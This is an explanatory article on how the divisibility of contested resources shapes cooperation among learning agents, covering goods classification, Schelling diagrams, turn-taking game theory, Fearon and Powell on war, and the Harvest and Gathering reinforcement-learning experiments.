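# How the divisibility of contested resources affects cooperation among learning agents

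## What makes a resource contested, and how learning agents are tested on it

Research on cooperation among learning agents studies what artificial agents do when each pursues its own reward and all depend on the same resources. In most experiments, researchers put the agents in a simple simulated world with something to contend for, such as fruit, a clean river or a prize that only one can hold, and observe what they learn to do. The field borrows many of its questions from economics and the study of human commons such as fisheries and pastures. One of the oldest is how much the outcome depends on the kind of resource the agents want.

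Five agents in an orchard with a hundred ripe apples can each take twenty at the same time, and no agent's share is worth less because the others have theirs. Five delivery robots with low batteries can't share a single charging point this way. Only one can plug in at a time, and if all five crowd the socket, it may be that none of them charges. The robots have to settle who goes first, and whether the same robot goes first the next day. Sharing the orchard also carries a risk, since the apples may not grow back if the agents strip every tree.

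### Rivalry, excludability and divisibility

A resource is rival when what one agent takes is no longer available to the others. Commons researchers often call this subtractability. Apples are rival, unlike a weather forecast. Excludability is how easily an agent can keep others from using the resource, and it depends on fences, locks and guards as much as on the resource itself. EconPort's *Classification Table for Types of Goods*, part of an online economics handbook, defines both properties similarly.

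A resource is divisible to the extent that several users can split it at the same time without reducing its total value. A rough test is to compare what the resource is worth to a single user with the combined value that several users get from it together. The resource is fully divisible if the two are equal. The further the combined value falls below the single-user value, the more the resource is an indivisible prize, meaning a good that only one agent can use at a time or that loses value when several claim it together.

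These properties vary separately. Apples and charging time are both rival, since what one robot uses is gone for the rest. Apples in an open orchard are hard to guard and easy to split. Locking them in a store makes them easy to guard without changing how easily they split. A charging point on a public street is hard to guard and hard to split. Moving it into a locked garage changes only how easy it is to guard. If it is instead left on the street and rewired so that five cables share the current, each robot charges at a fifth of the speed, and the charging point becomes divisible but no easier to guard. A good that is not rival hardly needs splitting, because everyone can have all of it, but its users may have to split the work of providing it.

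Economists usually sort goods by rivalry and excludability alone, in a table that goes back to the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom:

| | Easy to exclude others | Hard to exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: food, clothing | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, pastures |
| **Not rival** | Club goods: theatres, private clubs | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts |

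The table began with only private and public goods, in Paul Samuelson's 1954 essay. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and in 1977 the Ostroms added rival goods from which it is impossible or very costly to exclude people (*Introduction to Volume 2* of a collection on their work). The Ostroms' addition mattered because the economist Mancur Olson had defined public goods by exclusion alone, as Ostrom (2003) discusses in *How Types of Goods and Property Rights Jointly Affect Collective Action*. By that definition, a fishery and a weather forecast are both public goods, although only the fishery is depleted by use.

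The table sorts goods by physical traits. McKean, another scholar of common property, insists that who holds which rights over a good is a separate matter. Human communities attach bundles of rights to a single pasture or lake. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) argues against treating the two traits as static and intrinsic to a good. For example, an engineer can change how excludable a charging point is by putting it in a garage, and how divisible it is by adding cables.

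The table does not classify resources by divisibility. The open orchard and the street charging point are both in the common-pool cell, but the agents that use them face quite different problems.

### Ways of dividing a good

When a resource can be split without loss, agents can divide it by quantity, for example by each taking a set number of apples. They can also divide it by space, with each agent picking only from its own trees. Dividing by space requires the resource to be spread out and the agents to have some way to maintain boundaries.

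The charging point allows neither, but the robots can still divide it over time by taking turns. Turn-taking works only if the contest repeats, and only for agents that can wait long enough. If a charge takes an hour, the last of five robots waits four hours, which is too long if its battery dies after two. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of fair division in time, in which one indivisible good arrives in every round and the agents can share it only across rounds. The most regular way to do so is perfect alternation, in which each of *n* agents wins alone exactly once in every *n* consecutive rounds.

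When the contest happens only once, a lottery gives every robot the same one-in-five chance, though four of them still go without. The winner could also compensate the losers. Suppose the charge is worth 100 to whoever gets it. If the winner pays 20 to each of the other four, it keeps 20 and all five come out equal. This works only if the winner has something divisible to pay with and the losers can make it pay.

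In a simulation, the researcher can write the payment into the rules. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test games, includes a method called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. With five agents and a kept share of one fifth, a reward of 100 gives each agent 20, as at the charging point.

### Markov games, independent learners and social dilemmas

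The standard model for these experiments is the Markov game, in which several agents act step by step in a shared environment, each with its own rewards. The state of the environment at each step includes where the agents stand and which apples are ripe. Each agent sees part of that state, usually a window of squares around it, and picks an action such as stepping forward or turning. The agents' actions, along with some chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it sees.

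The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, multiplied a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. An apple a hundred steps away counted for about 0.37 of an apple at hand, and one at the far end of a 1,000-step episode counted for almost nothing. An agent with that discount gives limited weight to the orchard's later state, even if no other agent competes with it.

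Most agents in this literature are independent learners, meaning that each learns by trial and error from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave each agent its own neural network, which estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates its estimates based on what happens next. It does not reason about how the other agents learn. When a rival changes its behavior, the agent observes only that the same actions now bring different rewards.

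Joint habits are hard for learning agents to discover. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration is unlikely to produce an exchange of goods, even one that would greatly benefit both sides, because it takes a matching sequence of actions from two agents. Turn-taking is hard to discover for a similar reason, since a robot that steps back from a shared charging point gains nothing unless the others later step back in return.

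In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. Researchers use a slightly looser definition for Markov games. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones. Under their definition, an agent must get more reward from mutual cooperation than from either mutual defection or cooperating while the others defect. There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (defecting brings more reward than cooperating when many others cooperate), fear (defecting brings more reward when few others do), or both.

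Hughes and colleagues also follow an older division of such dilemmas into two types. In a public goods dilemma, an agent must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, an agent is tempted to deplete a shared resource for personal gain.

### How to read a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a plot of what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of others who cooperate. An invented example shows how it works. Five agents share an orchard. Each agent that spares the last apples on its trees adds 2 apples to everybody's harvest, its own included. An agent that strips its trees adds nothing for the others and gets 5 extra apples for itself. The two lines of the diagram then run through these points:

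| Number of others who spare | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that spares earns | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| An agent that strips earns | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

In every column, stripping yields 3 more apples than sparing, so a self-interested agent strips regardless of what the others do. The ends of the lines show that each agent gets 5 apples if all five strip and 10 if all five spare. When one agent switches from sparing to stripping, it gains 3 apples and the other four lose 8 in total.

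The lines can also cross. Suppose an orchard in which nobody spares yields nothing, so that the line for an agent that strips starts at 0 instead of 5. An agent now does better by sparing when no one else does (2 against 0), and by stripping once another agent spares (7 against 4). Self-interested agents can settle into a pattern where one spares and earns 2 while the other four earn 7 each. Each agent would still prefer that another be the one to spare. If the five took turns, each would average 6 a round, which is fairer but still less than the 10 each would get if all of them spared.

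Nobody can work out these lines by hand for an actual Markov game, so Hughes and colleagues estimated them. They trained agents in altered versions of their games, for instance by removing some agents' ability to do the shared work, and then measured the rewards that mixed groups earned. The result depends on which policies the researchers choose to represent cooperation and defection. Perolat and colleagues drew the same kind of diagram for agents that attack others and agents that do not, but in a crowded orchard it is far from obvious which of the two should count as the cooperator.

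### Four measures of how a group fares

The diagram describes incentives. Perolat and colleagues defined four measures of what a group of agents ends up doing, and later studies have reused several of them.

**Efficiency** is the total reward of all agents divided by the number of steps in the episode.

**Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality built from the differences between every pair of incomes. For *N* agents with total rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₙ it is

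E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Five agents with equal rewards score 1. If one agent earns 100 and the other four earn 25 each, the score is 0.7. If one agent takes everything, the score is 0.2, the lowest possible for five agents.

**Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that harvests steadily through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500. A group that strips the trees at an even pace in the first 200 steps and collects nothing afterward scores about 100.

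**Peace** is the average number of agents in play per step. It falls when one agent tags another, which removes the tagged agent from the game for a fixed number of steps. For example, with twelve agents and 25-step removals, 120 tags in a 1,000-step episode remove 3,000 agent-steps and lower peace from 12 to 9.

Each measure can mislead when read alone. A group that finds a single apple at step 900 scores as very sustainable. Equality depends on the period over which rewards are added up. Five agents who take strict turns winning one prize score 0.2 in any single round and 1 over five rounds. But over a hundred rounds, a group in which each agent holds the prize for twenty rounds in a row also scores 1, and that difference would matter a great deal for the robots at the charging point. Papadopoulos and colleagues built separate measures of alternation because the usual fairness scores do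 not measure who wins when.

### The games

In Gathering, the earliest of these games, Leibo and colleagues had two agents collect apples that regrow after a fixed delay, no matter how many the agents pick. Either agent can tag the other, and its only reason to do so is to have the apples to itself. In Harvest, by Perolat and colleagues, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. The unpicked apples are the stock, and the new growth that agents can harvest is the flow. Walled Harvest places the apples in regions with a limited number of entrances, which an agent can guard with its tagging beam.

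In Clean Up, a game by Hughes and colleagues, apples grow in a field some distance from a body of water that slowly fills with waste. As the waste builds up, fewer apples grow, and past a certain level none do. While one agent is away cleaning the water, the others can collect the apples. The game therefore combines a public good, the clean water, with a rival resource, the apples.

The Honey-Jar Game of Papadopoulos and colleagues has one prize per round, and at each step an agent either moves towards it or stays put. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed amount, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. In Fruit Market, a bartering game by Johanson and colleagues, agents pick apples and bananas into a private inventory and offer to trade one to three pieces of one fruit for one to three of the other.

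Researchers have used several of these games for years. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, included versions of Harvest and Clean Up in a common test suite. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, had eight language models play both games in teams of five, on maps whose rules the models had to discover for themselves.

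| Game | Rivalry | Excludability | Divisibility | Can overuse destroy a stock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | High | Low, but an agent can tag its rival out for a while | High, apple by apple | No, apples return after a fixed delay |
| Harvest | High | Low, with some control of an area through tagging | High, apple by apple | Yes |
| Walled Harvest | High | Higher the fewer the entrances | High, by apple or by region | Yes |
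| Clean Up | None for the clean water, high for the apples | Low | High for the apples; agents can share or rotate the cleaning | No, agents can clean the water again |
| Honey-Jar Game | High | Low beforehand; a lone arrival shuts the others out for that round | Low, ties waste part or all of the prize | No, each round brings a new prize |
| Bartering game | High | Low on the tree, complete once picked | High, in whole fruit | No, a tree bears again after 50 steps |

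Whether a resource can be divided sometimes depends on how much of it is left. Agents in Harvest can easily split a hundred apples, but when a patch is down to its last apple, only one agent can have it. Leibo and colleagues observe that any agent then has a reason to eat that apple before another does, even though this stops the patch from regrowing.

The games also differ in several properties at once, so comparing two of them does not isolate divisibility. The closest pair in the table is Gathering and the Honey-Jar Game, which both have a rival resource and no stock to lose. But Gathering has two agents that roam a map, can knock each other out of play and learn with neural networks. The Honey-Jar Game has up to ten agents that can only advance or wait, and in the main experiments they learn with lookup tables. Any of these differences might explain why agents behave differently in the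 two games. Versions of Harvest also differ from one another. In the 2017 version, an empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10 percent chance of regrowth at each step, while in the Melting Pot version the chance never exceeds 2.5 percent. In their version, Hughes and colleagues replaced the beam that removes an agent with one that fines it.

Changes made within a single game are better evidence. Perolat and colleagues built three maps with the same number and arrangement of apples. One has a single entrance to each region, one has two more entrances to each, and one has no walls, so the maps differ in little besides excludability. Papadopoulos and colleagues reran the Honey-Jar Game with a rule that splits the prize evenly among all agents that arrive together, which makes the prize divisible and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

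## How divisibility and the cost of collision change the incentives

An agent's best choice depends on how well a resource splits and on what agents lose when they collide over it. Three invented examples show this by changing one property of a resource at a time: an orchard, a charging point with two robots, and a charging point with three. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

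### A stock that agents can split but also use up

Suppose *n* agents share an orchard, and one agent considers picking an extra apple, which is worth 1 to that agent. Picking it destroys *k* apples of future growth that the *n* agents would have shared equally. The agent therefore gains 1 and loses *k*/*n*, while the group gains 1 and loses *k*.

The group does better by leaving the apple whenever *k* is above 1, but the agent does better by leaving it only when *k* is above *n*, so any *k* between 1 and *n* creates a social dilemma. With five agents and *k* = 3, the taker gains 1 apple and loses 0.6, and the other four lose 2.4 between them. If all five take an extra apple, each ends up 2 apples worse off than if nobody had. In the orchard example used to explain the Schelling diagram, stripping brought an agent 5 apples and destroyed 10, so *k* was 2 for a group of five.

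The apples in this example can be divided perfectly, but agents still overpick because each bears only part of the loss in future growth. If each agent has its own trees and can keep the others off them, *n* falls to 1 for those trees, and the agent bears the whole loss. It may overpick even then if it discounts the future too heavily. If *k* is 2 and the lost growth would have come 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the loss to 0.73, so even an agent alone in the orchard takes the apple.

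Under reward exchange, if each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward, the taker keeps only *s* of the extra apple. Its loss is still *k*/*n*, because all agents lose the same amount and exchanging equal losses leaves each with the same loss. An agent therefore does better by holding back when *s* is below *k*/*n*. With *k* = 3, this threshold is 60 percent for five agents and 3 percent for a hundred.

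Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a measure of this kind for social dilemmas in general. It is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the best outcome for the group is still every agent's best choice, whatever the others do. In some of their games, agents in large groups have to share almost all of their rewards. In others, the amount they have to share need not grow with the group if they can direct their transfers to suitable partners. The agents must commit to the transfers before they play, and Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce that commitment.

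Agents that meet season after season can also use threats. For example, all five might spare the extra apple until one of them takes it, and then all take it every season from then on. With *k* = 3, the first taker gains 0.4 once and loses 2 in each later season. The threat works if the agent gives the next season at least about 0.17 of the weight of the current one. With *k* = 1.2, the first taker gains more and then loses less each season, so the required weight rises to about 0.79. In both cases, the agents must be able to detect overpicking, and the punishment also harms those who showed restraint.

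### A prize that only one agent can hold

Two robots now share one charging point, and in every round each robot either claims it or yields. A robot that claims it alone gets 10, but if both claim it, they jam the socket and lose 2 each.

| | Robot B claims | Robot B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A claims** | A −2, B −2 | A 10, B 0 |
| **Robot A yields** | A 0, B 10 | A 0, B 0 |

A robot does better by yielding if it expects the other to claim, and by claiming if it expects the other to yield. The two outcomes in which one robot claims and the other yields are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither robot can gain by changing only its own choice.

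The game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, has this structure. Biologists use a version called hawk-dove for two animals that contest food. In the usual version of chicken, a player who yields does better if the other yields too, as when two doves share the food, but two robots that both yield at the charging point waste the round. If they could split the full 10 without loss, each would get 5 per round, the same as each would average by taking turns.

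When the contest repeats, the robots can alternate, with A claiming in odd rounds and B in even ones. A robot that claims out of turn immediately loses 2, so alternation is self-enforcing even for robots that care only about the current round. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise identify perfect alternation as an equilibrium of the Honey-Jar Game when two agents each make a single choice per round.

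The same reasoning makes monopoly stable, where one robot wins every round. If A always claims, B loses 2 each time it challenges and gains nothing. Alternation and monopoly both produce a total of 10 per round, but over a hundred rounds alternation gives each robot 500, while monopoly gives one robot 1,000 and the other nothing. A pattern in which A wins two rounds for every one that B wins is just as stable.

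B might still try to change the pattern by claiming anyway. It would lose 10 over five rounds of collisions, and if A then agreed to alternate, B would recover that with its first win. But A can also hold out in the hope that B gives up. The payoffs alone don't determine which of them gives in.

### How identical agents settle into a pattern

Choosing a pattern is especially hard for identical agents that can't communicate. They can't use a rule such as "A goes first", because nothing marks either of them as A. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, argued that such agents must begin by choosing at random. Once one claims and the other yields, their histories differ, and they can use that difference to decide what to do next. Under what he called the bourgeois convention, they repeat the same actions, so the first winner keeps winning, while under the egalitarian convention they swap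 actions.

The convention affects how hard the robots compete for the first win. Suppose they play two rounds and value both equally. A robot will choose at random only if claiming and yielding give it the same average reward, and this condition determines the probability *p* that each robot claims in the first round.

If the winner keeps the charging point, the first win is worth 20 and yielding is worth nothing. The condition is 20(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 0, so *p* is 10/11. If the loser gets the second round, a robot ends up with 10 whether it wins first or second. The condition is then 10(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 10*p*, and *p* falls to 5/11. (When the first round ends without a lone winner, the robots choose at random again in the last round, where they average 0.)

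| | Winner keeps it | Loser goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each robot claims in round 1 | 91% | 45% |
| Chance that exactly one claims | 17% | 50% |
| Average total reward per robot | 0 | 4.5 |

The gap is larger when the contest has no fixed end. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 100. If the first winner keeps the charging point forever, each robot claims 98 percent of the time until one claims alone, which takes 26 rounds on average. The expected losses from collisions cancel out the entire value of the prize. If the robots alternate after the first win, each claims about 57 percent of the time until then, the alternation starts after about two rounds, and each robot expects about 44 out of a possible 50.

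This gives identical agents a reason to prefer equal patterns even if they don't care about fairness. Bhaskar (2000), in *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games*, concluded that when such agents follow the same strategy, the most efficient equilibria must be egalitarian. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, showed that the initial fight causes a clear loss however patient the agents are, because patience makes the long-run advantage more valuable and so prolongs the fight.

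Many patterns divide the prizes roughly equally, so the agents still have to choose among them. Strict alternation slightly favors the robot that goes first. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first robot's stream of prizes is worth 52.6 and the other's 47.4. Bhaskar studied how to even this out in a related game, the battle of the sexes, where the less favored player also gets something. If the next round has at most half the weight of the current one, the best rule gives all later rounds to whoever lost the first. Above one half, infinitely many patterns make the two streams exactly equal, and the players have no obvious way to pick one.

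For very patient players, Kuzmics and colleagues derived a pattern in which the better payoff always goes to whoever is behind. With players A and B, it begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B and never becomes a repeating cycle. Simple rotation is slightly less equal but much easier to follow. In their laboratory experiments, groups of two and three people nearly always ended up rotating.

The case against monopoly is weaker when the agents differ. If one robot always starts closer to the charging point, both may take that as a sign that it will claim the point, so monopoly can begin without conflict. Independent learners don't reason about conventions, and they may end up with alternation, monopoly or neither.

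### When a collision still pays

Now suppose three robots use the charging point under the payoffs of the Honey-Jar Game, each choosing once per round, at the same time as the others. A lone claimant gets the full prize of 100. If two collide, each gets a smaller amount *c*, and if all three collide, they get nothing. Papadopoulos and colleagues set *c* at either a third or a ninth of the prize in their three-agent games.

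In a single round, a robot can never lose by claiming, because claiming gets it 100, *c* or 0, while yielding always gets it 0. A robot that claims during another's turn now gains *c*, so the rotation holds only if the robot would lose enough in later rounds by doing so.

Suppose that a single breach ends the rotation for good, after which all three claim in every round and get nothing. This breakdown is stable, since a robot that steps back alone still gets 0. The robot with the strongest temptation is the one that has just had its turn, because it has the longest wait. If *d* is the weight on the next round, its future turns are worth

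100*d*² + 100*d*⁵ + 100*d*⁸ + … = 100*d*² / (1 − *d*³)

The robot keeps to the rotation if this is at least *c*.

| Each of two colliding robots gets | The two together get | Lowest *d* at which rotation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1 (a ninth of the prize) | 22.2 | 0.33 |
| 33.3 (a third) | 66.7 | 0.53 |
| 50 (half) | 100 | 0.62 |

Softer collisions therefore make turn-taking harder to sustain and, past a certain point, unnecessary. If the charging point had three cables that shared the current without loss, all three robots could claim in every round and get 33.3 each. This is the same average as in the rotation, and none would have to wait.

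Soft collisions undermine monopoly more than they undermine rotation. A robot that is always shut out has no future turns to lose, so it gains by competing for the prize no matter how patient it is. But another unequal pattern can persist, in which the same two robots collide every round and collect *c* each. The third robot gets nothing whether it stays out or joins. If *c* is a third of the prize, this pattern wastes a third of the total value.

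Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, worked out a general condition for two players. Let *h* be the winner's payoff, *l* the payoff of the player who yields, and *t* what each gets in a collision. In their strategy, players choose at random until exactly one of them claims, then alternate, and go back to choosing at random if anyone breaks the pattern. If *t* is below *l*, this is an equilibrium at any level of patience. If *t* is above *l*, it is an equilibrium only when

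*d* > (*t* − *l*) / (*h* − *t*)

At the two-robot charging point, *h* is 10 and *l* is 0. If each robot's payoff from a collision were 2 instead of −2, the threshold would be 0.25. At 4 it would be 0.67, and it approaches 1 as the collision payoff approaches 5, where the robots split the prize without loss. The threshold rises so quickly because a higher collision payoff in this game both increases the gain from a breach and reduces the harm from the conflict that follows. With three robots, the second effect is missing because a collision of all three still yields nothing.

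The payoff for yielding matters as well, because a decent second-best option can make up for a prize that is hard to divide. In an example from Lau and Mui, two fishers choose between a good spot and a bad one, and split the catch if they pick the same spot. Suppose the good spot is worth 10. If the bad spot is worth 6, a fisher does better there than by sharing the good spot for 5, so alternation works at any level of patience. If the bad spot is worth 4, alternation requires *d* to exceed 0.2, and if it is worth 1, *d* must exceed 0.8.

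People seem less sensitive to this than the formula suggests. In *Learning, teaching, and turn taking in the repeated assignment game*, Cason, Lau and Mui (2013) had laboratory subjects play a low-conflict and a high-conflict version of the fishing game. Subjects often took turns in both, and those who had already taken turns successfully taught the pattern to new partners, which suggests experience can help with the problem of selection.

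Turn-taking also wastes turns when needs vary. *Which Way to Cooperate* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2007) compares alternation with a rule under which players enter only when the prize is worth a lot to them, in a game where each player's value is private. Suppose two robots compete for a battery charge each round. The charge is worth 20 to a robot with an empty battery and nothing to one with a full battery, and each robot is equally likely to be in either state. Alternation yields a combined average of 10 per round, because half of the turns go to a robot that doesn't need them. If each robot claims the charge only when its battery is empty, they collide a quarter of the time. The combined average is then 9 if each robot loses 2 in a collision, but 12.5 if each still gains 5. Claiming by need can therefore do better than taking turns when collisions are soft.

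### Is indivisibility the obstacle, or commitment?

Political scientists have debated a similar question about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and both sides could gain by agreeing on its likely result in advance. In his example, two sides dispute $100. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives it an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Both sides would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

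If the stake can't be split, one side gets $100 and the other gets nothing, so the second side would rather fight for an expected $30. Fearon accepted this as a logically possible cause of war, with the choice of a king as an example, but he found it less convincing than his other explanations. States can compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, draw lots, or take turns. He noted that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the dispute over the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War, two candidates could in principle have ruled in alternate years. Fearon argued that political conventions and domestic opposition prevented such a deal and made the throne indivisible in practice.

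Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. War is a costly lottery over the stake, so a lottery with the same odds and no fighting must be better for both sides, even if the stake cannot be physically split. In Fearon's example, a coin toss is worth $50 to each side, compared with $30 from war. The difficulty is that the loser of the toss, left with nothing, can still fight for an expected $30. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is of little use if the losing party can still go to court.

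Powell is right that an agreement better for both sides exists, but the form of the stake affects whether that agreement needs enforcing. If the two sides can split the $100 equally, each holds $50 and neither gains by attacking. But the loser gains by attacking if they have to toss a coin for the whole amount. The commitment problem in this example arises because the stake can't be divided, and it disappears if the winner can give the loser at least $30 in some other form as it takes the prize.

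The orchard best fits Powell's emphasis on commitment. The apples are already perfectly divisible, so making them easier to split would not help. When *k* is between 1 and *n*, all agents would gain from a promise of restraint, but each has a reason to break it.

The charging point with two robots fits neither view well. The prize is indivisible, but a coin toss would settle the dispute without any enforcement, since the loser would lose 2 by challenging the result. In Fearon's example, by contrast, the loser of the toss can expect to gain $30 by fighting. The two robots lack a shared way to choose a winner. Powell mentions in a footnote that Fearon suggested this sort of coordination failure as a further explanation for war, but considers it weak without a theory of why rational players would end up in a worse equilibrium when a better one exists. Bhaskar's argument offers a partial answer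 for identical agents that can't communicate, since they have to risk collisions before they can establish any pattern.

With three robots and soft collisions, it is again hard to commit to the result of a lottery, because each loser can hope to gain *c* by contesting the prize anyway. If the contest happens only once, the winner could pay each loser *c* to stay away. That leaves the winner about 78% of the prize if *c* is a ninth of it, but only 33% if *c* is a third. If the contest repeats and the robots are patient enough, future turns can replace the payments.

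Even patient agents may refuse to take turns if winning once makes an agent stronger. Powell showed that bargaining can break down when power shifts quickly, because the side about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its advantage. Lau and Mui acknowledge a related limit of their model, which is that players may be reluctant to take the bad turn first if the other player can use the good turn to change the game. If the first robot to charge could then lock the other out of the garage, the second would lose every later turn by waiting, so it would have good reason to fight for the first one.

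## Open access to a renewable stock in the Harvest game

Agents in Harvest can split the apples perfectly, and the open map has no walls to help them keep others out. How well they do depends on how much of the stock they leave unharvested. In 2017, Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on this map and rewarded each only for the apples it collected.

At every step, an agent moves one square, turns, stands still or fires its tagging beam. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side. An agent caught in the beam leaves the game for 25 steps. Tagging brings no direct reward or penalty, but the tagged agent misses the chance to pick apples, and the tagger loses time chasing and aiming.

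### Why the last apple in a patch matters

An empty spot can grow a new apple at any step. The chance depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An invented patch shows what this means for the harvest. It has five spots in the shape of a cross, far from any other apples and close enough together that every apple in the patch counts for every empty spot. Its growth is the number of empty spots times the chance for each:

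| Apples standing | Empty spots | New apples per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |

A full patch has no room to grow, and a nearly bare one grows slowly. Agents collect the most apples by leaving three in the patch and picking each new one, which yields about 100 apples over a 1,000-step episode. If they cut the patch to one apple and then leave it alone, it takes about 60 steps to get back to three. An agent that strips the patch gets only five apples, because a bare patch stays bare until the episode ends.

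With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the future harvest from a patch with one apple left is worth about 6 apples now to an agent that has the patch to itself. Eating the last apple is worth 1, so a lone agent should spare it. If twelve agents would share the future harvest equally, each one's share is worth only about half an apple, so an agent does better by eating the last apple. Sparing it is worth even less if another agent is likely to eat it a moment later.

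Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, and it learned to harvest efficiently without using up the stock. Agents failed to do this only when they had to share the stock.

### Three phases of learning

The group of twelve went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues called naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

The first phase lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random and picking the apples they came across. This left the stock healthy, and the group collected nearly as much as it ever would. The agents found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped. They learned to head for the densest patches.

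By about episode 900, the agents had become skilled enough at picking apples to strip the map roughly halfway through each episode. At its low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members moved at random.

Output began to recover at about episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, agents learned to tag a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. They then learned to do this when apples were more plentiful too. Because each tagged agent was out of play for 25 steps, fewer agents were harvesting at any moment, and the apples had time to grow back. Efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace steadily declined.

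This recovery was a side effect of conflict. Each agent tagged its rivals to get more apples for itself, not to protect the trees, and the agents never agreed to hold back.

A control run supports this explanation. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

The group also ended up with more conflict than it needed. After 3,000 episodes, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that tagged with agents that did not and compared their rewards. A tagger always earned more than a non-tagger, so self-interest led all twelve to tag. But the group's total was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. (Perolat and colleagues also tested walled maps and groups with only one tagger, in which agents could hold territory.)

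The healthy start depends on a large stock for the size of the group. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) tested four agents on a small grid with three trees and removed some of the apples partway through. Agents that moved at random ate the last apple in all 50 test episodes, while agents trained on their own rewards did so in 25. On this small map, the agents with some skill at harvesting also preserved the stock better.

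### Tagging when there is no stock to protect

In Gathering, picking apples never slows their regrowth, and an agent can remove a rival by hitting it twice with a beam. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to return and how long a removed agent stays out.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were slow to return and when a tag kept the rival out for longer. If apples return fast enough, a single agent can't collect them all, so it gains nothing by removing the other.

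Scarcity therefore encourages tagging in both games. In Gathering, removing a rival can't save any future growth, so at best it moves apples from one agent to the other. In Harvest, removing a rival also slows the depletion of the stock, which can raise the total harvest.

In Harvest, an agent that values future rewards has a reason to spare an apple. In Gathering, however, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor were more aggressive, probably because tagging a rival takes time now and benefits the tagger only later, when it has the apples to itself. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, perhaps because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

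Leibo and colleagues then paired aggressive and peaceful agents to see which did better. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent does better by being aggressive whatever the other does. Two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each got some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one got no time alone with them. Taking turns divides access to the apples over time, but the agents waste part of that time fighting.

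### How much reward agents have to share

Reward exchange offers a way to measure how far self-interest and the group's interest are apart. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, applied it to three games from the Melting Pot suite. If each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its reward and agent *i* earns *R*ᵢ in the game, agent *i* ends up with

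R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + ((1 − s) / (n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

When *s* is 1/*n*, each agent does best by maximising the group's total. The self-interest level, which Willis and colleagues had already defined for social dilemmas in general, is the largest *s* at which cooperating is still every agent's best choice. It lies between 1/*n* and 1, and a lower value means a harder dilemma.

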